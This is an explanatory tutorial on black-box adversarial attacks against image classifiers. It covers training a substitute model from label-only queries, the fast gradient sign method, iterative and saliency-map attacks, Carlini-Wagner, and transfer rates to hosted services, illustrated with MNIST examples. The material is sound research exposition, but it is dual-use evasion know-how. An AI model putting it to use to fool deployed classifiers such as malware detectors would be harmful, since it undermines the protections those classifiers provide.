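# Crafting transferable adversarial examples with white-box attacks on a substitute model

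## The setting: a hidden target and a known substitute

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Much of it concerns classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph and return a label such as "stop sign". An attacker can change a picture's pixels slightly so that a classifier returns a wrong label while a person still reads the picture correctly. The change is easy to compute for someone who knows the classifier's internal numbers. Companies that sell classification over the internet often keep those numbers secret, which seems to protect their classifiers from this attack.

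Hiding a classifier protects it less than it seems to. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who trains a private classifier to imitate the hidden one, computes the misleading changes on the private classifier, and submits the altered pictures to the hidden one. The hidden classifier is called the target model, or the oracle in the 2016 paper. The private one is called the substitute, or the surrogate in many other papers.

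### A classifier and its two gradients

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, stored as greyscale images 28 pixels wide and 28 high. A classifier receives each image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier is a function $F$ that turns such a list $x$ into ten probabilities, one for each digit, which add up to 1. It labels the image with the digit that has the largest probability.

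In a neural network, $F$ is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces ten raw scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The weights and constants are the parameters $\theta$. Even the small networks in the 2016 paper have over 100,000 of them.

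The loss measures how wrong the network is on one image. With $y$ as the correct label, the usual choice is

$$J(\theta, x, y) = -\log F_y(x),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. A probability of 0.9 makes the loss about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 makes it about 4.6.

Training and attacking use different gradients of the loss $J$. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta J$, which holds one number for each weight. The trainer keeps the images fixed and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, which holds one number for each pixel. That number is how fast the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. If it is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the loss by roughly 0.2.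 Changing the pixels in the directions that raise the loss pushes the network towards a mistake. Backpropagation, the standard method, computes both gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers.

### Adversarial examples and their size

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one and makes the model give the wrong output. How the perturbation is crafted matters more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which coined the term, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and about half the digits still got the right label. Crafted perturbations about one sixteenth that size caused the network they were made for to mislabel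 every digit.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label that the attacker chose beforehand. Szegedy and colleagues searched for targeted examples, and got one photograph classifier to label a series of unrelated pictures as an ostrich. Papernot and colleagues mostly pursued the easier untargeted goal. Any of nine wrong labels counts as a success on MNIST, and any of 42 on a set of 43 traffic signs, so little can be inferred about the success rate of one kind of attack from that of the other.

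Researchers measure the size of a perturbation $\delta$ in three main ways. One is the largest change to any single pixel, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. Another is the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The remaining one, $\|\delta\|_0$, simply counts the pixels that changed. They can disagree badly about which of two perturbations is the bigger, as two changes to a 784-pixel digit show (arithmetic, supposing no pixel runs off the 0-to-1 scale):

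| Perturbation | Largest change | Euclidean length | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 784 |
| 56 pixels by 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 56 |

The Euclidean lengths are close, but one image is covered in a grey haze and the other has scattered dots. Papernot and colleagues used an attack of each type and concluded that the choice depends on which kind of damage is acceptable. Their main experiments cap the largest change at $\varepsilon$.

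How visible a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is depends on the pixel scale and the kind of image. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is about 76 of the 255 steps between black and white, which would be obvious in a photograph. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies a similar value of 0.25 for MNIST by noting that each pixel there amounts to "ink" or "no ink", so people can easily read the altered digits. For a photograph, the paper uses 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Perturbed MNIST digits are therefore legible, but not indistinguishable from the originals.

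### What the attacker can see

An attack is white-box if it uses the parameters and gradients of the model it is computed on, and black-box if the attacker cannot see those of the target model. Black-box settings vary widely, since a service may return anything from a single label to ten probabilities with many decimal places.

Papernot and colleagues chose the stingy end. Their attacker can submit any input $x$ and gets back only the top label,

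$$\tilde{O}(x) = \arg\max_j O_j(x),$$

where $O_j(x)$ is the probability that the target assigns to class $j$. The attacker never sees the probabilities, the parameters, the number and type of layers, or the training data, and has no large labelled collection of images to fall back on. When they attacked a model on Amazon's machine-learning service, which did return probabilities, they threw the probabilities away and kept the label.

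This is a weak attacker, but the paper's phrase "no knowledge about the model" is a slight overstatement. The attacker still knows the format of the input pictures and the list of possible labels, and has a few representative pictures. In the tests, Papernot and colleagues attacked models in their own accounts, to which they had uploaded the MNIST training images. The hosting companies chose the training method without showing it to them, so they did not know the model. But the initial pictures for the substitute came from the MNIST test set, which closely resembles the training set. They recognized this problem and repeated the attack on one service, MetaMind, with 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

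The attacker cannot compute the target's gradient by backpropagation, because that requires the target's weights. If the target returned precise probabilities, the attacker could estimate the gradient by brightening one pixel at a time and querying again, which would take roughly 784 extra queries for every MNIST image. This method fails when the target returns only labels. Suppose that a small change lowers the target's probability for "7" from 0.98 to 0.97. The label is still "7", so the measured derivative is zero. The same happens for nearly every pixel of nearly every image, because the label is constant over wide regions of the input space and changes only at a decision boundary, the surface where one label gives way to another. The attacker also cannot record the target's label for every possible input, because 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each give $256^{784}$ possible images.

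Some targets have no usable slope, even for their owners. One example is a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests.

A substitute avoids these problems. The attacker trained it and knows every weight, so one pass of backpropagation gives $\nabla_x J$ for the substitute. The attacker uses this gradient in a white-box attack on the substitute, then uses the resulting images in a black-box attack on the target. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can craft any number of adversarial examples without further queries to the target.

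The attacker computes the perturbation only to fool the substitute, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will also fool the target. The attack therefore depends on transferability, which Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, define as the property that some examples made to mislead one model also mislead another, even one of very different design.

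### Training the substitute

The attacker starts with a small seed set of pictures, for instance ten of each digit, and picks a network of a kind that suits the task. The target labels the seeds, and the attacker trains the substitute on them. A hundred pictures are far too few to learn from, so the attacker now manufactures more. For each picture $x$ in the current set, the attacker takes the substitute's output for the label that the target gave, differentiates it with respect to every pixel, keeps only the signs, and takes a step:

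$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x F_{\tilde{O}(x)}(x)\right).$$

The step size $\lambda$ was 0.1 in most of the experiments. The attacker adds the new pictures to the old ones, has the target label them, retrains the substitute from scratch, and repeats the cycle. Papernot and colleagues call the expansion step Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

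The attacker queries the target in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, since that is where the attacker most needs to know what the target does. (As written, the formula raises the substitute's probability for the label already given. The researchers later found that reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds gave a better imitation.) Papernot and colleagues had also tried querying pictures made with random noise, but the resulting substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise does not look like the digits the target was built for. The new pictures only have to show where the target changes its label, even if they are poor digits. The aim is to match the target's decision boundaries with few queries, whether or not the substitute reads digits well.

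Each round adds one new picture for every old one, so $n$ seeds become $n \cdot 2^\rho$ pictures after $\rho$ rounds. With 100 seeds, the set reaches 6,400 pictures after six rounds. This is also the total number of queries, provided that the attacker keeps the old labels and queries the target only for new ones. Papernot and colleagues compare this total with the 50,000 labelled images used to train state-of-the-art models. Ten rounds of doubling, however, would take 102,400 queries. To limit this growth, they let the set double for the first few rounds and then expanded only a random sample of fixed size. With three rounds of doubling and 400 new pictures in each later round, the total falls to 2,000 queries for six rounds and 3,600 for ten.

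### Imitating a model and stealing it

A substitute resembles a stolen model, and the methods for building them overlap, but the aims differ. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set out to extract the model itself. An attacker may want to do this to avoid paying for each query, to learn about private training data, or to fool the model. Their simplest attack solves a system of equations for the model's parameters. A two-class logistic regression with $d$ inputs has $d + 1$ unknown parameters, and $d + 1$ queries that return exact confidence values are enough to work them out.

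Recovering a model's parameters takes more queries as the model grows. Papernot and colleagues point out that Tramèr and colleagues made 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small neural network, whereas 2,000 queries were enough to train substitutes with over 100,000 parameters. The comparison is slightly generous to the substitutes, since they imitate the target much more loosely, but a loose imitation may be enough for an attacker who only wants errors that carry over to the target.

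*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance, which is extraction in preparation for another attack, and accuracy from fidelity. If the target misreads a certain 4 as a 9, a copy built for accuracy should call it a 4, while a copy built for fidelity should call it a 9 because it is meant to reproduce the target's mistakes too. The paper classes the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues as fidelity extraction from labels alone.

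A substitute's fidelity to its target depends on which pictures one uses to measure it. The usual measure is agreement, the share of ordinary test pictures to which both models give the same label. But two models can agree on every test picture and still disagree on slightly perturbed versions, which are the pictures an attacker cares about. Jagielski and colleagues therefore note that reconnaissance for adversarial examples should measure fidelity on perturbed data.

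### Where the attack came from

Surrogates are older than the term "adversarial example". *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, describes attempts to get malicious PDF files past a detector that counted keywords in each file. In one scenario the attacker knew everything about the detector. In the other, the attacker knew which keywords it counted and what type of classifier it was, but did not have the trained model or its data. This attacker labelled 100 files with the detector's outputs, trained a surrogate on them, and used the surrogate's gradient to choose which keywords to add. The attacker only added keywords because removing content might have broken the file. The detector missed the altered files only slightly less often than when the attacker had full knowledge. The 2016 attack uses most of the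 same method, but its attacker knows less and its inputs are images, which are much more complex than keyword counts.

Szegedy and colleagues found that two networks share errors even when neither was trained to imitate the other. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and distorted test images just enough to fool one of them. The other network, which had the same design, got only 5.9% of these images wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the distortions from an average of about 0.06 per pixel (root-mean-square) to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. So the errors carried over, but mostly when the distortions were larger than they had to be to fool the first network. The experiments of 2016 allow even larger changes, of 0.3 per pixel and more.

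The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only a single gradient computation, and argued that models share errors because they behave largely linearly. The attacker still needed either inside knowledge of the target or a separate training set similar to the target's. Papernot and colleagues removed that requirement by having the target label pictures that the attacker had made, and reported that MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples at the best setting.

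*Transferability in Machine Learning*, a companion paper from the same year, extended the attack beyond neural networks. The targets included decision trees, support vector machines (which separate classes by the widest possible margin) and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which copy the labels of the most similar training examples). Papernot and colleagues also trained substitutes by logistic regression, using 800 queries each, and these misled models hosted by Amazon and Google. The target can be almost any model that returns a label, but the substitute has to be differentiable because its derivatives are used to make both the new training pictures and the final perturbation.

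## Computing a perturbation from the substitute's gradients

The attacker has full access to the trained substitute and tries to raise its loss on an image as far as possible while changing the image only slightly. A neural network's loss is too irregular to maximize exactly, so attackers use approximate methods. These differ in how they define a slight change and in how many gradients they compute per image.

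### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

Over a short enough distance, the loss behaves like a straight slope. With $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ as the input gradient at the original image,

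$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The loss on the original image is fixed, so only the sum matters. Each pixel adds its own product $g_i\delta_i$ to the sum, and the limit on one pixel does not depend on what happens to the others, so the attacker can deal with the pixels one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, the best change is $+\varepsilon$. If it is negative, the best change is $-\varepsilon$. Together these choices give

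$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

The sign discards the size of each derivative, so a pixel with a derivative of 0.001 changes by the same amount as one with a derivative of 5. This is because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so leaving one pixel unchanged does not allow a larger change to another. Under a limit on Euclidean length, the pixels share a single limit, and the best perturbation is the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant that uses the gradient in this way, the fast gradient value method.

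For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label $y$ with the chosen wrong label $t$ and reverses the sign of the perturbation, as Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) explain in *PRADA*. The perturbation becomes $-\varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$, which lowers the loss for $t$ and so makes that label more probable.

Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the perturbation shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the shift is 9.8. If every weight had that magnitude and the signs of the changes were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.35. In this example, the crafted perturbation shifts the score 28 times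 as far as random noise of the same size per pixel.

The method is exact for logistic regression because the loss depends only on the score, which is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on digits altered with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. They also attacked a maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

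Goodfellow and colleagues took results like these as evidence that neural networks are close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that claim on networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. The original image and its altered version lay in different regions, so the network was not linear between them, and the line joining them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found more support for the claim. Along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the raw score of the wrong label rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9 on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

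These findings are compatible, since a path can have many slight bends and still run roughly straight. Carlini and Wagner also used a stronger attack that makes smaller changes, so their paths were probably shorter. The gradient at the original image gives an attacker a good estimate of which direction to perturb the image, but a rougher estimate of how far.

### One image and two models

Let $x = (0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$ be a four-pixel image, which is small enough to work through the whole attack by hand. The substitute and the target model each compute a score, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A positive score means the model predicts the correct class.

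The substitute has weights $(2,\ -1,\ 0.5,\ 1)$ and constant $-1$, so its score is $1.2 - 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.55$. The target has weights $(1.5,\ -0.5,\ -0.5,\ 1.2)$ and constant $-0.6$, so its score is 0.45. Both models classify this image correctly. The attacker knows only the substitute's weights.

If the substitute is a logistic regression with score $s$, its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the model's weights multiplied by $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Here $p$ is 0.634, and the gradient is about $(-0.73,\ 0.37,\ -0.18,\ -0.37)$. The attacker keeps only the signs, darkening pixels 1, 3 and 4 and brightening pixel 2, each by $\varepsilon$.

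| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the pixel | −ε | +ε | −ε | −ε | |
| Effect on the substitute's score | −2ε | −ε | −0.5ε | −ε | −4.5ε |
| Effect on the target's score | −1.5ε | −0.5ε | +0.5ε | −1.2ε | −2.7ε |

At $\varepsilon = 0.15$ the substitute's score falls to $0.55 - 0.675 = -0.125$, and the substitute misclassifies the image. The target's score falls to $0.45 - 0.405 = 0.045$, which is still slightly above zero, so the attack fails to transfer. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the scores are $-0.35$ and $-0.09$, and both models are wrong.

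The third pixel accounts for much of the difference. The substitute gives it a positive weight and the target a negative one, so darkening it lowers the substitute's score but raises the target's by $0.5\varepsilon$. An attacker who could see the target's weights would brighten the pixel instead, which would lower the target's score by $0.5\varepsilon$ and increase the total reduction from $2.7\varepsilon$ to $3.7\varepsilon$. This direct attack would fool the target at any $\varepsilon$ above 0.122, while the attack through the substitute needs an $\varepsilon$ above 0.167.

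The two models' gradients are similar overall. The cosine of the angle between them, known as gradient alignment, is 0.87. If the gradients had disagreed on an important pixel, the result would have been much worse for the attacker. Suppose the target's first weight were $-1.5$ and its constant were 1.2. Its score on the original image would still be 0.45, but the same perturbation would raise that score by $0.3\varepsilon$, so a larger $\varepsilon$ would only increase the target's confidence in the correct answer.

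### Keeping the result a valid image

In the example no pixel leaves the range from 0 to 1. On real images many would, since a black pixel cannot get darker. The usual remedy is clipping, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, give a formula that enforces the pixel range and the limit $\varepsilon$ together:

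$$\operatorname{Clip}_\varepsilon(x'_i) = \min\{1,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; x'_i\}\},$$

where $x_i$ is the original pixel and $x'_i$ the altered one. For a pixel that starts at 0.9 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the formula allows anything from 0.6 to 1.

The derivation still holds with clipping, because each pixel has its own permitted interval and the best choice under the linear approximation is still one end of it. But clipping makes the attack weaker than $\varepsilon$ suggests. MNIST digits, for example, sit on black backgrounds, so the clipped perturbation is zero wherever following the gradient would darken a background pixel. Whether an experiment clips can therefore affect its results. Clipping is optional for the fast gradient sign method in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial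 Examples Library* (2016).

An image file also stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker has to round. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely matters for the fast gradient sign method at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where each pixel moves by about 25 steps. Their own attacks make much smaller changes, which rounding can partly undo. When rounding made an attack fail, they adjusted one pixel at a time until it worked again.

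### Many small steps

The gradient at $x$ describes the slope at $x$, and the slope may be different a distance $\varepsilon$ away. Kurakin and colleagues, whose refinement Carlini and Wagner describe, therefore split the move into several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The attacker starts with $x^{(0)} = x$ and repeats

$$x^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{Clip}_\varepsilon\!\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right),$$

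where the step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The clipping always refers to the original image $x$. Without it, ten steps of 0.05 could move a pixel by 0.5, however small $\varepsilon$ was supposed to be. Mathematicians call this return to the permitted set a projection.

Iteration changes nothing in the four-pixel example. A linear model's weights are the same everywhere, so three steps of 0.05 end where one step of 0.15 does. The benefit of iterating comes from curvature. Suppose the loss rises as a pixel brightens from 0.50 to 0.58, then falls. One step of 0.15 takes the pixel to 0.65, past the peak. Steps of 0.05 take it to 0.55 and then 0.60, where the derivative has changed sign, so the next step returns it to 0.55.

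Small steps also allow more elaborate searches. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) follow the gradient itself rather than its sign and search for the best length for each step. They allow up to 1,000 steps and usually need about a hundred. For non-linear models they run the search twice, once from the original image and once from the permitted image closest to a random example of the opposite class. This makes the search less likely to get stuck on a minor peak of the loss. Another popular variant adds momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

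Carlini and Wagner report that the iterated method gives better results than the single step. That holds for the model whose gradients the attacker uses, because a more thorough search finds more of that model's weaknesses. Some of those weaknesses may be unique to the substitute, and exploiting them won't fool the target.

### Changing a few pixels by a lot

Limiting the largest change to any pixel spreads the perturbation over the whole image. An attacker who instead limits the number of changed pixels should choose the ones that most affect the network's output and change each as much as possible. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) developed a targeted attack based on this idea in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It uses the derivatives of the network's outputs rather than those of the loss.

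The attacker gives every pixel $i$ a saliency value, which measures how useful it would be to brighten that pixel if the aim is label $t$:

$$S(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \ne t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j \ne t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

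The conditions in the top line rule out a pixel if brightening it would lower the output for label $t$ or raise the combined output for all the other labels. Every other pixel's saliency is the product of these two effects. The attacker changes the most salient pixel, recomputes the derivatives, and repeats until the network returns label $t$ or the number of changed pixels reaches a preset limit.

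If the outputs are probabilities, this formula is more complicated than it needs to be. Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image, so their derivatives add up to 0, and therefore

$$\sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}.$$

The two conditions are now the same condition, and the saliency of every pixel that meets it is simply

$$S(x,t)[i] = \left(\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}.$$

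Squaring positive numbers does not change their order. The attacker ends up brightening whichever pixel raises the probability of label $t$ the fastest.

This simplification does not apply to the attack that Papernot and colleagues ran in 2015. They took the derivatives one layer earlier, at the ten raw scores, because softmax produces extreme derivatives. Raw scores can all rise together, so the two conditions become separate tests, and very few single pixels pass both. The attack therefore looks for pairs of pixels. In one example from the paper, a pixel has a derivative of 5 for label $t$ and 0.1 for the other labels combined, so it narrowly fails the second test. Another pixel has $-0.5$ and $-6$, so it fails the first. Their sums are 4.5 and $-5.9$, so the pair passes both. Searching pairs takes longer, since 784 pixels form 306,936 of them.

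Later work suggests that raw scores may be the worse choice. Wiyatno and Xu ran the attack with probabilities and with raw scores on an MNIST network, each time targeting the wrong label that was easiest to reach. It changed 17.9 pixels on average with probabilities and 52.0 with raw scores. A possible explanation, given in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), is that the formula counts lowering a label's raw score as progress even when the label's probability is already zero and lowering the score further gains nothing. The paper therefore gives less weight to the derivatives of improbable labels.

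Papernot and colleagues tested the 2015 attack on the same network they used to compute it. They took 30,000 MNIST digits and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits by setting pixels to full white. They succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average, or about 4% of the image. Darkening pixels instead worked only 64.7% of the time.

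They also asked volunteers to identify the digits. The volunteers correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of the altered digits with no more than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more pixels changed.

### How the saliency method transfers

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used the saliency method on substitutes of nine designs and tested the resulting images on a target they trained themselves. They counted any wrong label from the target as a success. The average transfer rate was 14.70% when the attack set 7.14% of the pixels (56 of 784) to full brightness, and 55.53% when it set 28.57% (224 of 784).

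These figures look less impressive next to the reading test of the year before. The target misclassified more than half the examples when 28.57% of the pixels were changed, which is twice the share at which volunteers began to misread the digits. The 2016 experiments did not include a new reading test, so nobody knows how many of those images were still legible. An image that people also misread is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and the transfer rate at 28.57% probably includes a good number of such images.

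Smaller changes to each pixel keep the digits easier to read but make the adversarial examples transfer less often. In the 2015 test, people read the altered digits about as well as the originals when the attack changed each chosen pixel by no more than 0.7. In a 2016 experiment that altered 39.80% of the pixels, reducing the change from 1 to 0.7 cut the transfer rate roughly in half. Papernot and colleagues point out that the number of altered pixels was fixed, so the attack could not compensate for smaller changes by altering more pixels.

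A comparison of the saliency method with the fast gradient sign method used the same total amount of change for both, defined as the change per pixel multiplied by the share of pixels changed. Changing every pixel by 0.4 gives a total of 0.4, and so does changing 40% of the pixels by 1. At that total, the two methods did about equally well, though which one transferred better depended on the substitute.

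That result depends on the measure. The Euclidean length of the perturbation is 11.2 for the fast gradient sign method and 17.7 for the saliency method (arithmetic, ignoring clipping), so the saliency method needed 58% more change by this measure to do as well. Scattered figures in the 2016 paper suggest that the saliency method may be ahead when the total is smaller. With a substitute of the same design as the target, the fast gradient sign method had a transfer rate of only 22.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, while the saliency method averaged 55.53% over all nine designs at a total of 0.29. This comparison is weak evidence because the totals are not quite equal and transfer rises steeply in this range.

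The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient per image, so it suits an attacker who wants thousands of examples quickly. The saliency method recomputes its derivatives after changing each pair of pixels, but it leaves most of the image unchanged. Changing so little can be decisive for inputs other than images. Papernot and colleagues suggested in 2015 that altering few features would make it easier to attack malware detectors, because a program is harder to modify than an image.

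The saliency method also has to change more pixels when it changes each one less. Wiyatno and Xu tested a version that can brighten or darken pixels and accepts any wrong label. With full-sized changes, it altered 14.9 pixels on average, and the perturbation had a Euclidean length of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any pixel, it altered 31.5 pixels, but the length fell to 1.71. They tested these examples only on the network they were made for, but the 2016 result for smaller changes suggests that the subtler version would transfer worse.

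### Crossing the boundary and going past it

An attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the substitute's label, or for the perturbation within a fixed limit that makes the substitute as wrong as possible. Demontis and colleagues call the results minimum-distance and maximum-confidence attacks. In symbols, a minimum-distance attack solves

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \ \text{receiving a wrong label},$$

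and a maximum-confidence attack solves

$$\max_\delta J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Minimum-distance attacks are well suited to measuring how fragile a model is, but they are of little use for fooling a different model. They produce examples on the substitute's decision boundary or barely beyond it, and the target's boundary is in a slightly different place. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in terms of minimum distance in 2013, and the 2015 saliency method follows the same logic by stopping as soon as the label changes.

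In the four-pixel example, the substitute changes its label when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.122, and a minimum-distance attacker stops there. The target's score at that point is still 0.12, so it labels the image correctly. To fool the target too, the attacker has to go beyond $\varepsilon = 0.167$, where the substitute's score is $-0.20$. Since the attacker cannot see the target's boundary and doesn't know how much further to go, it is sensible to go as far as the limit allows.

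Carlini and Wagner's attack lets the attacker choose how far past the boundary to go. It minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$ and $c$ balances the two terms. As long as another label scores higher than $t$, $f$ is positive and the search pushes towards $t$. Once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, $f$ cannot fall any further, and the search only tries to make the perturbation smaller. With $\kappa = 0$ the result lies on the boundary. A larger $\kappa$ demands a lead, and the perturbation grows accordingly.

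Carlini and Wagner's standard attacks use $\kappa = 0$ and produce very small perturbations. When they compared versions of the attack on MNIST with randomly chosen target labels, one of the best produced perturbations with an average Euclidean length of 3.47, less than half the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.3. But the search takes a lot of computation. In those tests, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value.

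The fast gradient sign method comes closer to the maximum-confidence approach, though it only crudely approximates the maximum. It moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, even when a smaller change would be enough. Carlini and Wagner observe that its designers aimed for speed rather than the smallest perturbation. That makes the method less suitable for measuring a model's weaknesses, but it is useful in a transfer attack because the extra change can push the image across the target's decision boundary as well as the substitute's.

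A larger perturbation helps only if its direction is roughly right for the target. In the four-pixel example, each increase in $\varepsilon$ lowers the target's score because the models agree on which direction to change three of the four pixels. With the altered weight and constant, they agree on only two, and no value of $\varepsilon$ is large enough to fool the target. In a real network, the direction that lowers the target's score can also change as the perturbation grows, so the target may still classify an example correctly even when the substitute misclassifies it with high confidence.

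Demontis and colleagues write that researchers now widely accept that high-confidence examples transfer better. They add that these examples require larger changes. Szegedy and colleagues' early MNIST experiment suggests that size is not the only reason they transfer better. Increasing the size helped a great deal when the direction came from another model's gradient, but hardly at all when the direction was random.

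Papernot and colleagues took this into account in 2016 by changing the saliency method so that it stopped after altering a preset share of the pixels, rather than when the substitute changed its label. The original version needed to alter an average of 32 pixels to fool the MNIST network it was computed on. The new version altered 56 pixels at its lowest reported setting, but only about one example in seven fooled the target.

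## Results on handwritten digits

The success rate of a batch of adversarial examples is the share that the substitute misclassifies, and the transfer rate is the share that the target misclassifies. Only the transfer rate matters to the attacker, but the success rate is much easier to raise, because the attacker controls the substitute and can increase $\varepsilon$ until nearly every example fools it. Papernot and colleagues did this in *Transferability in Machine Learning* with five deep networks, each trained on a different set of 10,000 MNIST digits. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, almost every example crafted on one of the networks fooled that network, but the lowest transfer rate between two networks was only about 49%.

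Papers also measure transfer in slightly different ways. In the main 2016 experiments, the rate is the share of all crafted examples that the target misclassifies. That includes examples that failed to fool the substitute and digits that the target misclassified before the attack. The formal definition in the companion paper counts only digits whose predicted label changes, so a 4 that the target classifies as a 9 both before and after the attack is not counted. The difference is small for an accurate target.

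### What to compare a transfer rate with

Since the target makes some mistakes on unaltered digits, its transfer rate does not start from zero. Suppose that the target misclassifies a share $e$ of ordinary digits and a share $r$ of adversarial examples. Even if every digit it misread before stays wrong, the attack has caused errors on a share

$$\frac{r-e}{1-e}$$

of the digits that the target used to read correctly. With $e = 5\%$ and $r = 25\%$, that is about 21%. The true share is higher if some of the original mistakes happen to come right.

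Changing a picture in any direction causes some errors, and random noise of the same size per pixel as the attack gives an idea of how many. *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017) added a more demanding baseline, the difference of means. To turn a 3 into an 8, the attacker averages many 3s and many 8s, then shifts the picture in the direction from the average 3 to the average 8. This requires some labelled digits but no model or queries, so a substitute model is only worth using if it does better.

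The success rate of a direct attack, which uses the target's own gradient, is a rough upper limit on the transfer rate. A transfer rate of 60% is impressive if the same method applied directly to the target reaches 65%, but mediocre if it reaches 100%. This comparison requires computing or estimating the target's gradient, so it is missing from the experiments on commercial services.

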